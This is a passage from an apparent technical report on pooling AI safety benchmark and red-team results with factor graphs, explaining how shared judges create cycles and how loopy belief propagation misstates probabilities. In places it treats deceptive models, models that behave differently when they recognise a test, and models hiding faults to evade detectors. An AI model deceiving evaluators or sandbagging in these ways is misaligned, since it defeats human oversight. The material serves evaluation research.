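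The ratio of 127 also depends on the 100 answers being independent, and near-copies among the questions would make it far too large. Clean scores can be much weaker evidence than they look. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 with the hypothesis that it does so for one in 2,000. If a benchmark of 520 independent prompts produces no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio of the first hypothesis to the second is still 0.77.

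Benchmark 4 keeps the result of every question and uses an item-response factor. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question i a difficulty $b_i$ and a discrimination $a_i$, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted to safety benchmarks uses the S-shaped logistic function σ, and "passing" means giving the safe answer. A harsh judge can enter as an amount c added to every question's difficulty:

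$$P(x_i = 1 \mid \theta, J_2) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta - b_i - c\,J_2)\big)$$

J₂ is 1 if the second judge over-flags and 0 if it doesn't. To get a factor that joins H₂ and J₂, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of all the observed answers and averages the product over θ, using one distribution of θ for deceptive models and another for honest ones.

This is more work than counting failures, but a count treats all questions as equally informative. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, but was hard to estimate from so few models. When they estimated it using half the models, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. Adding prior distributions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%.

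### Factors for red-team reports

A red-team finding can have several possible causes, and any one of them can be enough. The usual factor for this is the noisy-or, which is common in medical diagnosis. *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (2013) explains that when a patient has two diseases that can cause a symptom, the symptom is absent only if both fail to cause it. Jaakkola and Jordan (2011), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, give the general formula, which in terms of red-team reports is:

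$$P(\text{report} \mid x_1,\dots,x_m) = 1 - (1-q_0)\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-q_i)^{x_i}$$

Each $x_i$ is 1 if cause $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and $q_i$ is the probability that cause $i$ alone would produce the report. The "leak" $q_0$ is the probability that something outside the graph would produce it.

The report of a fraudulent message has three possible causes: H₁, H₂, and M, the claim that the attack tool tends to record successes that didn't happen. Suppose that on their own they produce the report with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the leak is 0.02. If the model complies with harmful requests and the tool is faulty, but the model is not deceptive, the probability of the report is 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.608. The formula needs four numbers, whereas a full table for three yes-or-no causes needs eight.

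An evaluator shouldn't treat a missing report as a clean result unless the red team says it looked for the problem. *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2013) estimates that QMR-DT, a large diagnostic model, implies at least ten times as many negative findings as positive ones, yet written-up cases contain similar numbers of each. Doctors evidently record abnormal findings more often than normal ones, and red teams probably do the same.

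### Two reports of the same weakness

The two cipher reports concern the same weakness. If the second team was always likely to find what the first had found, its report adds little to the case for H₁. The graph therefore needs a variable V, the claim that the cipher weakness exists, and a factor L connecting V to H₁. Both reports attach to V instead of H₁.

Suppose that half of all compliant models have this weakness, and 5% of the others do. Each team reports it with probability 0.6 if it is there and 0.02 if it isn't (ignoring the tool's reliability for now). One report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.31/0.049 = 6.3 for H₁. Two reports have a ratio of 9.8, and further reports can't raise it above 0.5/0.05 = 10, the ratio if the evaluator knew for certain that the weakness exists. Naive pooling would give the two reports a ratio of 40, which would be correct if the second team had found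 a different weakness that was equally informative and independent of the first given H₁.

A lot therefore depends on whether two findings are the same. Software security has fairly good methods for deciding this. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) matched each finding to the vulnerability that a public patch had fixed. By this standard, GPT-5.5 rediscovered two of six target vulnerabilities. It also found a third important bug while working on a different task, which a simple success rate would have missed. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) counts distinct crash signatures, the traces that a program leaves when it fails, as a stand-in for distinct vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks leave no such trace, so someone has to judge whether a cipher prompt and a prompt in a rare language exploit one weakness or two. In this example, the answer changes the ratio by a factor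 of four.

Repeated findings also help estimate how much remains undiscovered. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats testing like a survey of species and uses the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 200 attacks turn up five weaknesses exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next attack finds a new one is 5/200, or 2.5%.

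V sits between the hazard and the reports, so adding it creates no cycle. Kaur describes a much larger bottleneck of the same kind, in which a model might recognise that it is under test and follow a single policy throughout. The results together could then give no more information about the hazard than the policy itself.

### Counting the cycles

The full graph has six variables: H₁, H₂, V, J₁, J₂ and M. It has 13 factors, five of which are priors. The other eight are:

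| Factor | Form | Variables it joins |
|---|---|---|
| L (hazard to weakness) | probability table | H₁, V |
| B₁ (benchmark 1) | error table | H₁, J₁ |
| B₂ (benchmark 2) | error table | H₁, J₁ |
| B₃ (benchmark 3) | binomial | H₂, J₁ |
| B₄ (benchmark 4) | item response | H₂, J₂ |
| R₁ (human team, cipher) | error table | V |
| R₂ (tool, cipher) | noisy-or | V, M |
| R₃ (tool, fraudulent message) | noisy-or | H₁, H₂, M |

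These eight factors have 16 edges, and the priors on H₁, H₂, J₁, J₂ and M add one each, which makes 21. A tree with 19 nodes would have 18 edges, so the graph has three independent cycles:

- H₁ – B₁ – J₁ – B₂ – H₁
- H₁ – B₁ – J₁ – B₃ – H₂ – R₃ – H₁
- H₁ – L – V – R₂ – M – R₃ – H₁

The shortest cycle is the one that two flags from one judge created in the running example. A similar cycle appears whenever a shared cause affects two results that bear on the same hazard. A shared cause can also create a longer cycle through two hazards, as J₁ does in the second cycle. J₂ affects only one result and creates no cycle, so the evaluator can average it out in advance.

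Leaving a grader out of the graph can remove cycles, but it can also lead people to misread what results have in common. For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues interpret one hidden variable as the handling of context-dependent harm. The two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones of their eight that grade answers by searching for set phrases, so the variable may partly measure the grading method.

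### Cycles that an evaluator can remove

A negative finding can remove cycles from the graph. If the third red team had found nothing, R₃ would be the probability of no report, 0.98 × 0.5^H₁ × 0.7^H₂ × 0.8^M. This product would split into three factors that each involve only one variable, and two of the three cycles would disappear. Jaakkola and Jordan call negative findings "benign" for this reason. The factors for positive findings don't split this way, and the running time of the exact algorithm discussed in their paper grows exponentially with the number of positive findings.

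The reverse is true in the earlier example of red teams with a shared blind spot. A team reports a finding with probability 0.5 if the hazard is real and there is no blind spot, and with probability zero otherwise. This probability splits into a product of one term for each variable. The probability of a clean result does not split this way, because a clean result could mean either that there is no hazard or that there is a blind spot. Clean results from several such teams therefore create cycles.

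A second way to remove a cycle is to merge factors. Rapp, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Optimization of Factor Graphs for Symbol Detection*, state the rule: replace two factors with their product, and join the new factor to every variable that either of them touched. B₁ and B₂ both join H₁ and J₁, so their product does too. If the judge flags both benchmarks, the evaluator squares each entry of the error table:

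| Hazard real (H₁) | Judge over-flags (J₁) | One flag | Two flags, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| yes | no | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| no | yes | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.81 |

With only these two results, the graph is a straight line again, and belief propagation on it gives the exact probability of 0.553 found earlier. The merging added no computation, because the new table is no larger than the ones it replaced. Winn points out a similar fix for the job test, where the two questions that need both skills can share one variable, but warns that real problems seldom allow such a simple fix.

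Merging produces a larger table when the factors touch different variables. In the full graph, multiplying factors until no cycle is left would produce one table over five variables, with 32 rows. That is trivial for a computer, but larger graphs soon become computationally demanding. Rapp and colleagues note that the computation needed to pass messages through a factor joined to d yes-or-no variables is proportional to 2^d. *Strengthening Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2021) adds that calculating a merged table's exact size in advance takes as much memory as building it, and therefore uses rules of thumb to choose which factors to merge.

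When nine judges each grade ten benchmarks of one hazard, all nine judges of a benchmark see the same answers, which may be unusually bad or good by chance. Each benchmark therefore needs a variable for how bad or good the model's answers actually were. Without these variables, each verdict would depend only on the hazard and the judge, and each judge's ten verdicts could still be merged into one small table. With them, the 90 verdicts join 90 different pairs of variables, and the graph has 81 independent cycles. Removing the cycles by multiplying factors together would take a table over all 20 variables, with about a million rows. More efficient exact methods could use tables of about 2,000 rows, but with 30 judges and at least as many benchmarks, even those methods would need tables with billions of rows.

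Organisations that pool their results can create cycles too. *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) observes that when two communicating agents have more than one variable in common, combining their information creates cycles. It restores a tree by grouping some of the variables. Two evaluators who share only a hazard could join their graphs without creating a cycle, but if they also used the same judge, joining the graphs would create one.

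### Sparse and dense grading

Crowdsourcing researchers often avoid short cycles by how they assign tasks to workers. *Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* (Ok, Oh and colleagues, 2016) gives each task to a few randomly chosen workers, typically three or five, and each worker a limited number of tasks, so the graph around almost any task looks like a tree. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) relies on the same property.

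If each of 1,000 answers has three graders and each grader grades ten answers, an evaluator would need 300 graders. Random assignment would create about 81 short cycles, each formed by two graders who share the same two answers. If all 300 graders graded every answer, there would be about 22 billion of these cycles.

Usually, a few LLM judges grade every answer, which makes the graph dense. Assigning three of nine judges to each answer at random would reduce the grading, but any two judges would still both grade about 83 of the 1,000 answers. Counting each prompt variant as a new judge would only make the graph look sparser, since variants of one model have a lot in common. Dense grading also provides more evidence than sparse grading about how each judge behaves.

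The hazard is a bigger obstacle because many answers in a safety evaluation bear on the same one, so any judge who grades two of them closes a cycle through it. In crowdsourcing, each task has its own true answer, unrelated to the others. Ok and colleagues prove that belief propagation is close to the best possible method on their random graphs, given enough workers for each task, but their proof relies on the tree-like structure of those graphs, so it doesn't apply here.

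Evaluators can still assign judges so that each grades only one benchmark for each hazard. In the small example, the second judge could take over benchmark 2. The graph would still have three cycles, but the shortest would have six edges instead of four. For the calculation alone, merging B₁ and B₂ would be better, because it removes the short cycle without reassigning a judge. Reassigning is probably still worthwhile, since two flags from different judges are better evidence than two from one.

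### Where the numbers come from

The structure of the graph is the easier part. Every factor also needs probabilities, and for most of them there is little data.

Judge error tables are the easiest to estimate, because people can label a sample of answers and compare their labels with the judge's. But the error rates may not hold for another system. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the real successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An evaluator can add the length and type of task to the table, but this takes many labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided simulated records into 48 types, the types with at least five labelled examples of each outcome covered only 21% of the cases with 600 labels, and 80%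 with 4,800.

An evaluator can estimate judges' error rates without human labels by comparing the judges with one another. Ameur and colleagues show that three judges are enough if their errors are independent given the truth, and that two generally aren't. If the errors are dependent, the evaluator needs outside information to say how dependent they are. This is awkward because the shared-cause variables are meant to capture that dependence.

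Red-team factors need to include how often an attack produces a finding when the hazard is absent. Kaur points out that a published attack success rate doesn't provide this. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against hazardous and harmless models alike, a failed attack is no evidence either way. One way to measure the rates with and without the hazard is to create models with a known flaw. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious on part of a test, as a model hiding its faults might be. Their detector caught at least 80% of these models, with a false-alarm rate fixed at 10%. The running example uses the same rates, 0.8 and 0.1, for a sound judge. Models that hide faults without being instructed to might be harder to catch.

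Medicine has much better data for setting priors. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (2013), QMR-DT took its disease priors from data on about 192,000 hospital patients. The safety benchmark study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the largest of its kind, covered 192 models, and nobody knows which of them are hazardous.

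The couplings between rare hazards are the hardest numbers to estimate. If two hazards each independently affected 1% of models, the expected number of models with both among those 192 would be 0.02. No analysis of such data could distinguish independent hazards from ones that usually occur together. *CARE*, which learns hidden biases from the judges' scores alone, has a similar limit, because the number of samples its guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of the probability of the rarest combination of true quality and bias. In the running example, that combination is a real hazard with an over-flagging judge, which has probability 0.04. If the hazard's prior were 0.001 instead of 0.2, this combination would be 200 times rarer, and the guarantee would require 40,000 times as many samples.

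In practice, people set such numbers by judgement. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a graph of the criteria for grading an LLM's answers in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. Some criteria in the graph count fully only if others are met. When a required criterion fails, they multiply the probability of the dependent one by 0.6, 0.2 or 0, depending on the type of link. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016) ran loopy belief propagation on graphs of how an attacker could move through a computer network in *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*. They concede that their probabilities of successful attacks are rough estimates, but argue that this matters less because administrators use the results to decide which threats to handle first. That is reasonable for ranking threats, but an evaluator who compares a pooled probability with a fixed danger threshold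 needs that probability to be roughly accurate.

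## What happens to a probability when messages travel round a cycle?

Loopy belief propagation usually gives a wrong probability when the graph has a cycle, even if every number in the graph is right. *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops* (Weiss, 1997) derives a formula for the error in graphs with exactly one cycle. It does this by showing that the algorithm gives the exact answer to a different problem, in which the same evidence appears repeatedly.

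### A triangle of flaws

Suppose an evaluator thinks that three flaws, A, B and C, tend to occur together. Each pair has a factor that equals 0.9 if the model has both flaws or neither, and 0.1 if it has only one of them. Before any testing, each flaw is as likely as not. Then a finding about A comes in with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which on its own makes A 70% likely. (These numbers are invented.)

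The exact marginal of A is 0.70. Nobody has tested for B or C, and the factors are symmetric between presence and absence, so linking A to these two flaws adds no information about A. Enumeration confirms this, since summing the product of the three pair factors over B and C gives 0.756 whether or not the model has flaw A.

Loopy belief propagation gives a probability of 0.902. In each round, every variable sends a message to both of its neighbours. A's message makes B 66% likely, B's message makes C 62.8% likely, and C's message, taken alone, would make A 60.2% likely. That last message contains only the original finding, weakened by three couplings, but the algorithm counts it as new evidence. The exclusion rule doesn't prevent this, because it only stops a variable from sending a neighbour's message straight back to that neighbour.

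A second copy of the finding travels round the triangle in the opposite direction. Each copy has a likelihood ratio of 0.602/0.398 = 1.515, so together they raise the odds on A from 2.333 to 2.333 × 1.515² = 5.36, a probability of 0.843. The inflated messages then travel round the triangle again.

| Rounds | Copies of the finding that have come back to A | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.700 |
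| 3 | 2 | 0.843 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.883 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.896 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.900 |
| Limit | | 0.902 |

The beliefs in B and C settle at 0.883, although their exact marginals are 0.690.

The cycle exaggerates evidence against A as well as evidence for it. If the finding had pointed to a 30% chance of A, the belief would have been 9.8%. A cycle like this one can therefore cause false reassurance as easily as a false alarm. The messages settle smoothly in both cases, so there is no visible sign of the error.

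### The unwrapped tree

Weiss explains the repetition with an "unwrapped network", a tree built from the original graph. The tree starts with the variable of interest as its root, connected to its neighbours. Each variable at the edge of the tree then gains copies of all its neighbours except the one it grew from, and this step repeats. Each copy has the same evidence and couplings as the original. Weiss proves that after n rounds on the original graph, the messages reaching a variable are the same as those reaching the root of the tree after n steps of growth. Belief propagation is exact on trees, so the belief after n rounds is the exact marginal of the root in that tree.

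For the triangle, the unwrapped tree is an endless chain of linked flaws that repeats A, B, C in both directions, with the same finding attached to every copy of A. If these were all distinct flaws, and a third of them each had a separate positive finding, 0.902 would be the right answer. The belief settles because distant copies have almost no influence on the root.

The unwrapped chain also explains why the method works as well as it does. On a single cycle, the chain repeats every piece of evidence equally often, except at the ends. Weiss therefore describes the evidence as double counted "in equal amounts", which exaggerates the conclusion without favouring one finding over another.

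The chain also differs from the triangle in that its copies of A can take different values, whereas in the real problem the model either has the flaw or it doesn't. *Accuracy Bounds for Belief Propagation* (Ihler, 2012) describes a smaller tree that deals with this, in which each branch ends as soon as it returns to a variable it has already visited. If all the variables are yes-or-no and all the factors join pairs, some choice of fixed values at those end points always makes the root's probability exactly right. For the triangle, the tree has two branches, each ending in a copy of A. Fixing one copy at "yes" and the other at "no" makes their influences cancel, which leaves the correct 0.70. This tree can become enormous when a graph has many cycles, so it is more useful for explaining the error than for removing it.

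### The formula for a single cycle

Weiss's formula comes from writing one trip round the cycle as a matrix. Each coupling is a 2 × 2 table, and the evidence about a variable is a table with its two numbers on the diagonal. Multiplying them in order gives a matrix K for the whole trip. For the triangle, starting at A and listing "no" before "yes":

$$K = \begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}^{3}\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0\\0&0.7\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2268&0.1708\\0.0732&0.5292\end{pmatrix}$$

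If a message v arrives at A, the message that arrives after one more trip round the cycle is Kv, up to rescaling. An eigenvector of K is a vector whose direction K leaves unchanged, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which K scales it. Repeated multiplication by K turns almost any starting message towards the principal eigenvector, which is the one with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues in this example are λ₁ = 0.566 and λ₂ = 0.190, and the principal eigenvector, rescaled to sum to 1, is (0.335, 0.665). Both of A's incoming messages converge to this vector. Multiplying them by the evidence gives 0.3 × 0.335² for "no" and 0.7 × 0.665² for "yes", which normalises to a belief of 0.902 in "yes".

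The same matrix also gives the exact marginals. The lower-right entry, 0.5292, sums the products of the factors over every combination in which A is "yes" at both the start and the end of the trip. The upper-left entry does the same for "no". Only these combinations can occur, so dividing each diagonal entry by the sum of the two, the trace, gives the marginals. For "yes", this is 0.5292/0.756 = 0.70. The other two entries cover trips in which A starts at one value and ends at the other. These trips are impossible in the real problem, but they affect the eigenvector and therefore the belief.

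It remains to connect the two. Put the eigenvectors of K into the columns of a matrix P. Standard algebra then gives each diagonal entry as

$$K_{ii} = \lambda_1 P_{i1}(P^{-1})_{1i} + \lambda_2 P_{i2}(P^{-1})_{2i}$$

Weiss shows that the belief $b_i$ equals $P_{i1}(P^{-1})_{1i}$. The message from one direction is proportional to the first column of P, and the message from the other direction, multiplied by the evidence, is proportional to the first row of its inverse. Because P times its inverse is the identity matrix, the two products $P_{i1}(P^{-1})_{1i}$ and $P_{i2}(P^{-1})_{2i}$ add up to 1, so the second one is $1-b_i$. Dividing by the trace, λ₁ + λ₂, gives the exact marginal p in terms of the belief b:

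$$p = \frac{\lambda_1 b + \lambda_2 (1-b)}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

For flaw A, this is (0.566 × 0.902 + 0.190 × 0.098)/0.756 = 0.70. The formula can also be written as a correction to the belief:

$$p = b - \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}(2b-1)$$

(Weiss's memo prints a plus sign in this version, which contradicts the formula it comes from.)

The ratio of the eigenvalues can be measured from the messages. As they settle, the change on each trip round the cycle is λ₂/λ₁ times the change on the previous trip, or about a third for the triangle. Slow convergence on a single cycle is therefore a sign of a large error. Weiss tried the correction on a cycle of four variables with the same 9 to 1 couplings. The raw beliefs were overconfident, and the corrected ones matched exact enumeration to machine precision.

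*Cycle-based Cluster Variational Method for Direct and Inverse Inference* (2016) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to interpret. Let Q be the product, round the cycle, of the correlations that belief propagation estimates between neighbouring variables. Then:

$$p - \tfrac12 = \frac{1-Q}{1+Q}\left(b-\tfrac12\right)$$

In the triangle, the estimated correlations are 0.69, 0.69 and 0.71, so Q is 0.336, the same as λ₂/λ₁. The fraction is about one half, so the belief is about twice as far from 0.5 as it should be. If Q is near zero, the belief is almost exact.

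This correction has little practical use, because exact inference on a single cycle of yes-or-no variables takes very little computation and the correction doesn't carry over to graphs with several cycles. The formula is more useful for showing which features of a graph make the error large.

### Coupling strength and cycle length

Q is a product of correlations, so it shrinks as the couplings get weaker or more numerous. The next table varies the cycle but keeps the single finding that makes A 70% likely. The exact marginal is 0.700 in every cell.

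| Each factor favours agreement by | 3 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 3 | 0.722 | 0.703 | 0.700 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.780 | 0.727 | 0.702 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.902 | 0.826 | 0.738 |
| 19 to 1 | 0.971 | 0.931 | 0.835 |

Short cycles with strong couplings cause most of the error. In the extreme case where the three flaws always occur together, the copies of the finding return at full strength and the belief rises to 1.

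One weak factor can be enough to limit the distortion around the whole cycle. If two of the triangle's factors favour agreement by 9 to 1 and the third only by 11 to 9, the belief in A is 0.722, the same as in a triangle where all three factors are 7 to 3. Weller, Tang and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Bethe Approximation* that such a graph is almost a tree. They also found that the estimated relationship between two variables can be badly wrong even when the estimates for each variable alone are fine. In this triangle, before any finding comes in, B and C agree with probability 0.85, mostly because both are strongly tied to A. Belief propagation gives 0.55, the value in the weak factor alone. Its output may therefore mislead an evaluator who wants to know whether two flaws occur together.

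Ihler bounds the error without knowing the exact answer. The method treats the values at the points where cycles close as completely unknown, and calculates how much they could change the root's probability after the couplings have weakened their influence. For the triangle with 7 to 3 couplings, this guarantees that the true probability of A lies between 0.61 and 0.81. With 9 to 1 couplings, the range is 0.09 to 0.999, which is useless. The bound is therefore informative mainly where the belief was already fairly accurate.

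Strong direct evidence about a variable also reduces the error, at least in percentage points. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (Knoll, 2022) found that strong couplings degrade the algorithm's performance and strong local evidence improves it. In the 9 to 1 triangle, a finding that makes A 99% likely produces a belief of 99.9%, an error of less than one point. When the finding makes A 70% likely, the error is 20 points.

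For rare hazards, even a small absolute error can matter. By symmetry, evidence that puts A at 1% produces a belief of 0.11%. The error is again less than one percentage point, but it understates the risk by a factor of nine. An evaluator whose threshold for action is 0.5% would wrongly decide not to act.

### Two flags from one judge

Two flags from one judge, as in the running example, form the shortest possible cycle. Merging the two flag factors gives the exact answer, 0.553. Suppose the evaluator leaves them separate and runs loopy belief propagation instead. Starting from H, the matrix for one trip is:

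$$K = \begin{pmatrix}0.1088&0.0416\\0.1664&0.1348\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the two sums from the earlier exact calculation. The eigenvalues are 0.206 and 0.038, and the belief is 0.577. That is only about 2 points too high, whereas naive pooling gave 0.745. For this graph, including the shared judge matters much more than how the evaluator does the inference.

In this case, as in the triangle, the belief is on the same side of 0.5 as the exact answer but further from 0.5, though for a different reason. H and J are alternative explanations for the first flag, so raising the probability of H lowers that of J. This makes the second flag look more trustworthy, which raises the probability of H again. Two competing links in a row therefore reinforce H, just as two links that favour agreement would.

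If only one of the links is competitive, λ₂ is negative and the belief ends up too close to 0.5. This happens when the judge flags one benchmark and passes the other. Loopy belief propagation then gives a hazard probability of 0.283, while the exact value is 0.260. The error is much larger if one of the triangle's three 9 to 1 factors favours disagreement. The finding about A then comes back as evidence against itself, and the belief is 0.570 instead of 0.70. Physicists call such a cycle frustrated, because no combination of values satisfies all its factors. Loopy belief propagation can therefore be underconfident as well as overconfident, and an evaluator has to look at the signs of the couplings to know which.

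### Variables outside the cycle

For yes-or-no variables on a single cycle, the belief always falls on the same side of 0.5 as the exact marginal. This follows from the formula because λ₁ is positive and larger in absolute value than λ₂, and the trace is positive. So a decision that depends only on whether a flaw is more likely than not will be right even if the probability is badly off, but this is not guaranteed for a decision with any other threshold.

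Loopy belief propagation can also put a variable attached to the cycle from outside on the wrong side of 0.5. Suppose a fourth flaw, D, has a 9 to 1 factor with A and no link to B or C. A separate test of D gives a clean result that would, on its own, put the probability of D at 0.3. The exact marginal of D is 0.454, so the model probably doesn't have this flaw, but loopy belief propagation gives 0.523. The message from A to D carries the inflated weight of the finding about A, and D's clean result is too weak to offset it. Weiss shows the same failure for one of the three variables outside the cycle in a seven-variable network. He also shows that applying the correction to the messages that leave the cycle makes every belief exact.

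The guarantee also fails for variables with three or more possible values, such as a hazard graded "low", "medium" or "high". Weiss found in random trials with three-valued variables that the error is still small when the messages settle quickly. However, the value with the highest belief may not be the most probable one. Continuous scores follow different rules.

### Several cycles

Once a second cycle is present, copies of the evidence can return by more than one route, and the unwrapped tree branches instead of forming a chain. More flags from the same judge show how the error grows. Here, the evaluator again leaves the flag factors separate, so that each flag after the first adds a cycle:

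| Flags from the same judge | Independent cycles | Exact | Loopy belief propagation | Naive pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.553 | 0.577 | 0.745 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.574 | 0.644 | 0.909 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.583 | 0.691 | 0.971 |

Loopy belief propagation remains much more accurate than naive pooling, but its error rises from 2 points to 11. With a fifth flag, the messages no longer converge when they all update at once.

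Loopy belief propagation can be far less accurate in graphs where every variable influences every other, and can turn very weak evidence into near certainty. Suppose there are five flaws, and every pair has a factor that favours agreement by 3 to 1, which is much weaker than the couplings in the original triangle. A single weak finding puts flaw A at 0.51, which is also the exact marginal. The algorithm gives a belief of about 0.98, whereas in a triangle with the same 3 to 1 couplings it would give 0.513. If the finding put A at 0.49 instead, the belief in the five-flaw graph would be about 0.02.

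Weller and colleagues worked out when this starts for graphs in which every variable has d neighbours, all the factors favour agreement equally, and there is no other evidence. The exact marginals in these graphs are all 0.5, but the algorithm's approximation begins to favour extreme beliefs once each factor favours agreement by more than d to d − 2. For five fully linked flaws, d is 4 and the threshold is 2 to 1. For ten, the threshold is 9 to 7, which is mild enough that an evaluator might well add such a coupling without much thought. *On the Convexity and Reliability of the Bethe Free Energy Approximation* (2024) found that, on four types of graph, errors in the marginals rise steeply when the coupling passes a critical value, and then stay high.

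The extreme beliefs come partly from the approximation itself, so more rounds of messages can't fully correct them. Koehler (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Belief Propagation to Global Optima*, studied graphs whose couplings all favour agreement and proved that, from a suitable starting point, the algorithm quickly approaches the best solution its approximation allows. Even that solution often differs from the true marginals.

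The beliefs usually stay on the correct side of 0.5. Weller and colleagues found that they rarely crossed 0.5 in experiments on graphs with ten fully linked variables, weak evidence and couplings that favour agreement. Weiss ran 10,000 trials on a graph with several cycles and random factors, and the beliefs gave the wrong value for at least one variable in 247 of them. When he gave the same graph the factors of a small turbo code, the failure rate was 16%.

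Weiss had much better results with a variant called belief revision, which replaces the sums in the message rule with maximums. It never settled on a wrong answer in the random trials, and settled on one in under 0.1% of the turbo-code trials. But belief revision looks for the most probable combination of values for all the variables. An evaluator could use it to find that the most probable combination is a hazardous model with a sound judge, but would still lack the probability of the hazard, which pooling is supposed to produce.

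## Are pooled scores with error bars affected in the same way?

Pooled scores with error bars are only partly affected. If the results are numbers with Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors and the messages settle, loopy belief propagation gives exactly the right pooled score on any graph. The error bar around that score is usually wrong, and in most cases of interest it is too narrow.

Many evaluation results are already numbers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, arranges benchmark results in a grid, with a percentage for each model on each benchmark. An evaluator who pools such scores treats a hazard as a matter of degree, such as how strongly a model tends to deceive its users, and estimates a mean and a variance for it. The variance is the square of the standard deviation and sets the width of the error bar. Each message then needs only two numbers, and the method is called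 Gaussian belief propagation.

### Direct links and overall correlations

A Gaussian model of several quantities has a covariance matrix, which lists how much each pair varies together. The inverse of this matrix, the precision matrix J, corresponds more closely to the graph. Ortiz and colleagues explain that covariances include correlations that arise through other variables, whereas an entry of J is zero when no factor directly joins the two variables. Each diagonal entry of J is 1 divided by the variance that a quantity would still have if all the others were known.

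Rescaling the other entries gives the partial correlations:

$$r_{ij} = -\frac{J_{ij}}{\sqrt{J_{ii}J_{jj}}}$$

According to *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026), a partial correlation measures the part of the dependence between two variables that the other variables don't mediate.

Suppose an evaluator measures three tendencies in a model: deceiving users (A), hiding capabilities (B) and tampering with tests (C). Every diagonal entry of the precision matrix is 1, and every pair has a partial correlation of r = 0.4. (These numbers are invented too.) The ordinary correlation between A and B is then 0.67, because they are also connected through C. Correlations between benchmark scores are ordinary correlations, so an evaluator can't use them directly as link strengths. With three equally linked tendencies, r has to be below 0.5, so entering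 0.67 wouldn't give a valid probability distribution.

### Why the means are exact

*Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology* (Weiss and Freeman, 1999) proves that the means are exact at any fixed point, however many cycles the graph has. The proof uses the unwrapped tree, which is built from repeated copies of the graph's nodes and on which belief propagation is exact.

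In a Gaussian model with 1s on the diagonal, the mean of each variable satisfies a simple equation:

$$\mu_i = h_i + \sum_j r_{ij}\,\mu_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the direct evidence about variable i, and the sum runs over its neighbours. Every copy of a variable inside the unwrapped tree has the same evidence and neighbours as the original, so it satisfies the same equation. Giving each copy the true mean of its original therefore solves all these equations. Only the copies at the outer edge of the tree differ, because they lack some neighbours, but this does not affect the result at a fixed point.

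Variances don't carry over in this way. Weiss and Freeman show that, once the outer edge of the tree has negligible influence, the true variance of A is the sum of the covariances between the root and every copy of A, including the root itself. Belief propagation gives only the root's covariance with itself.

One test used a 25 × 25 grid of unknown values, with observations at about a fifth of the points. The computed means matched the exact means to machine precision. The computed variances were slightly too small, with a median error of 0.018, while the true variances averaged 0.322. The errors were largest at the points where the messages took longest to settle.

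### Which walks the variances leave out

*Walk-Sums and Belief Propagation in Gaussian Graphical Models* (Malioutov, Johnson and Willsky, 2006) gives an explanation that also predicts the direction of the error. A walk is any sequence of steps along the links of the graph, and it can repeat links and variables. Its weight is the product of the partial correlations along it. For a large class of models, the true variance of a variable is the sum of the weights of all walks that start and end there (with 1s on the diagonal, as before). Its mean is the sum of the weights of all walks that end there, each multiplied by the evidence at the walk's starting point.

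In the triangle, the true variance of A begins:

$$1 + 2r^2 + 2r^3 + 6r^4 + 10r^5 + \dots$$

The 1 is the walk with no steps. The two walks of weight r² go to B or C and straight back. The two of weight r³ go round the triangle, one in each direction. Loopy belief propagation gives only:

$$1 + 2r^2 + 6r^4 + 20r^6 + \dots$$

The remaining terms come from backtracking walks, which undo every step they take. A walk round the triangle returns to A in the real graph, but in the unwrapped tree it ends at a different copy of A, so it doesn't count towards the variance of the root. It still counts towards the mean, which includes walks from every starting point.

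The mean can therefore equal the true variance even when the algorithm gets the variance wrong. If r is 0.4 and the only evidence is h = 1 on A, the mean of A is 2.14, which is also A's true variance, but the algorithm gives a variance of 1.67 in the same run. An evaluator could recover the correct variances by running the algorithm once for each variable, with h = 1 on that variable as the only evidence, but this would take many more messages.

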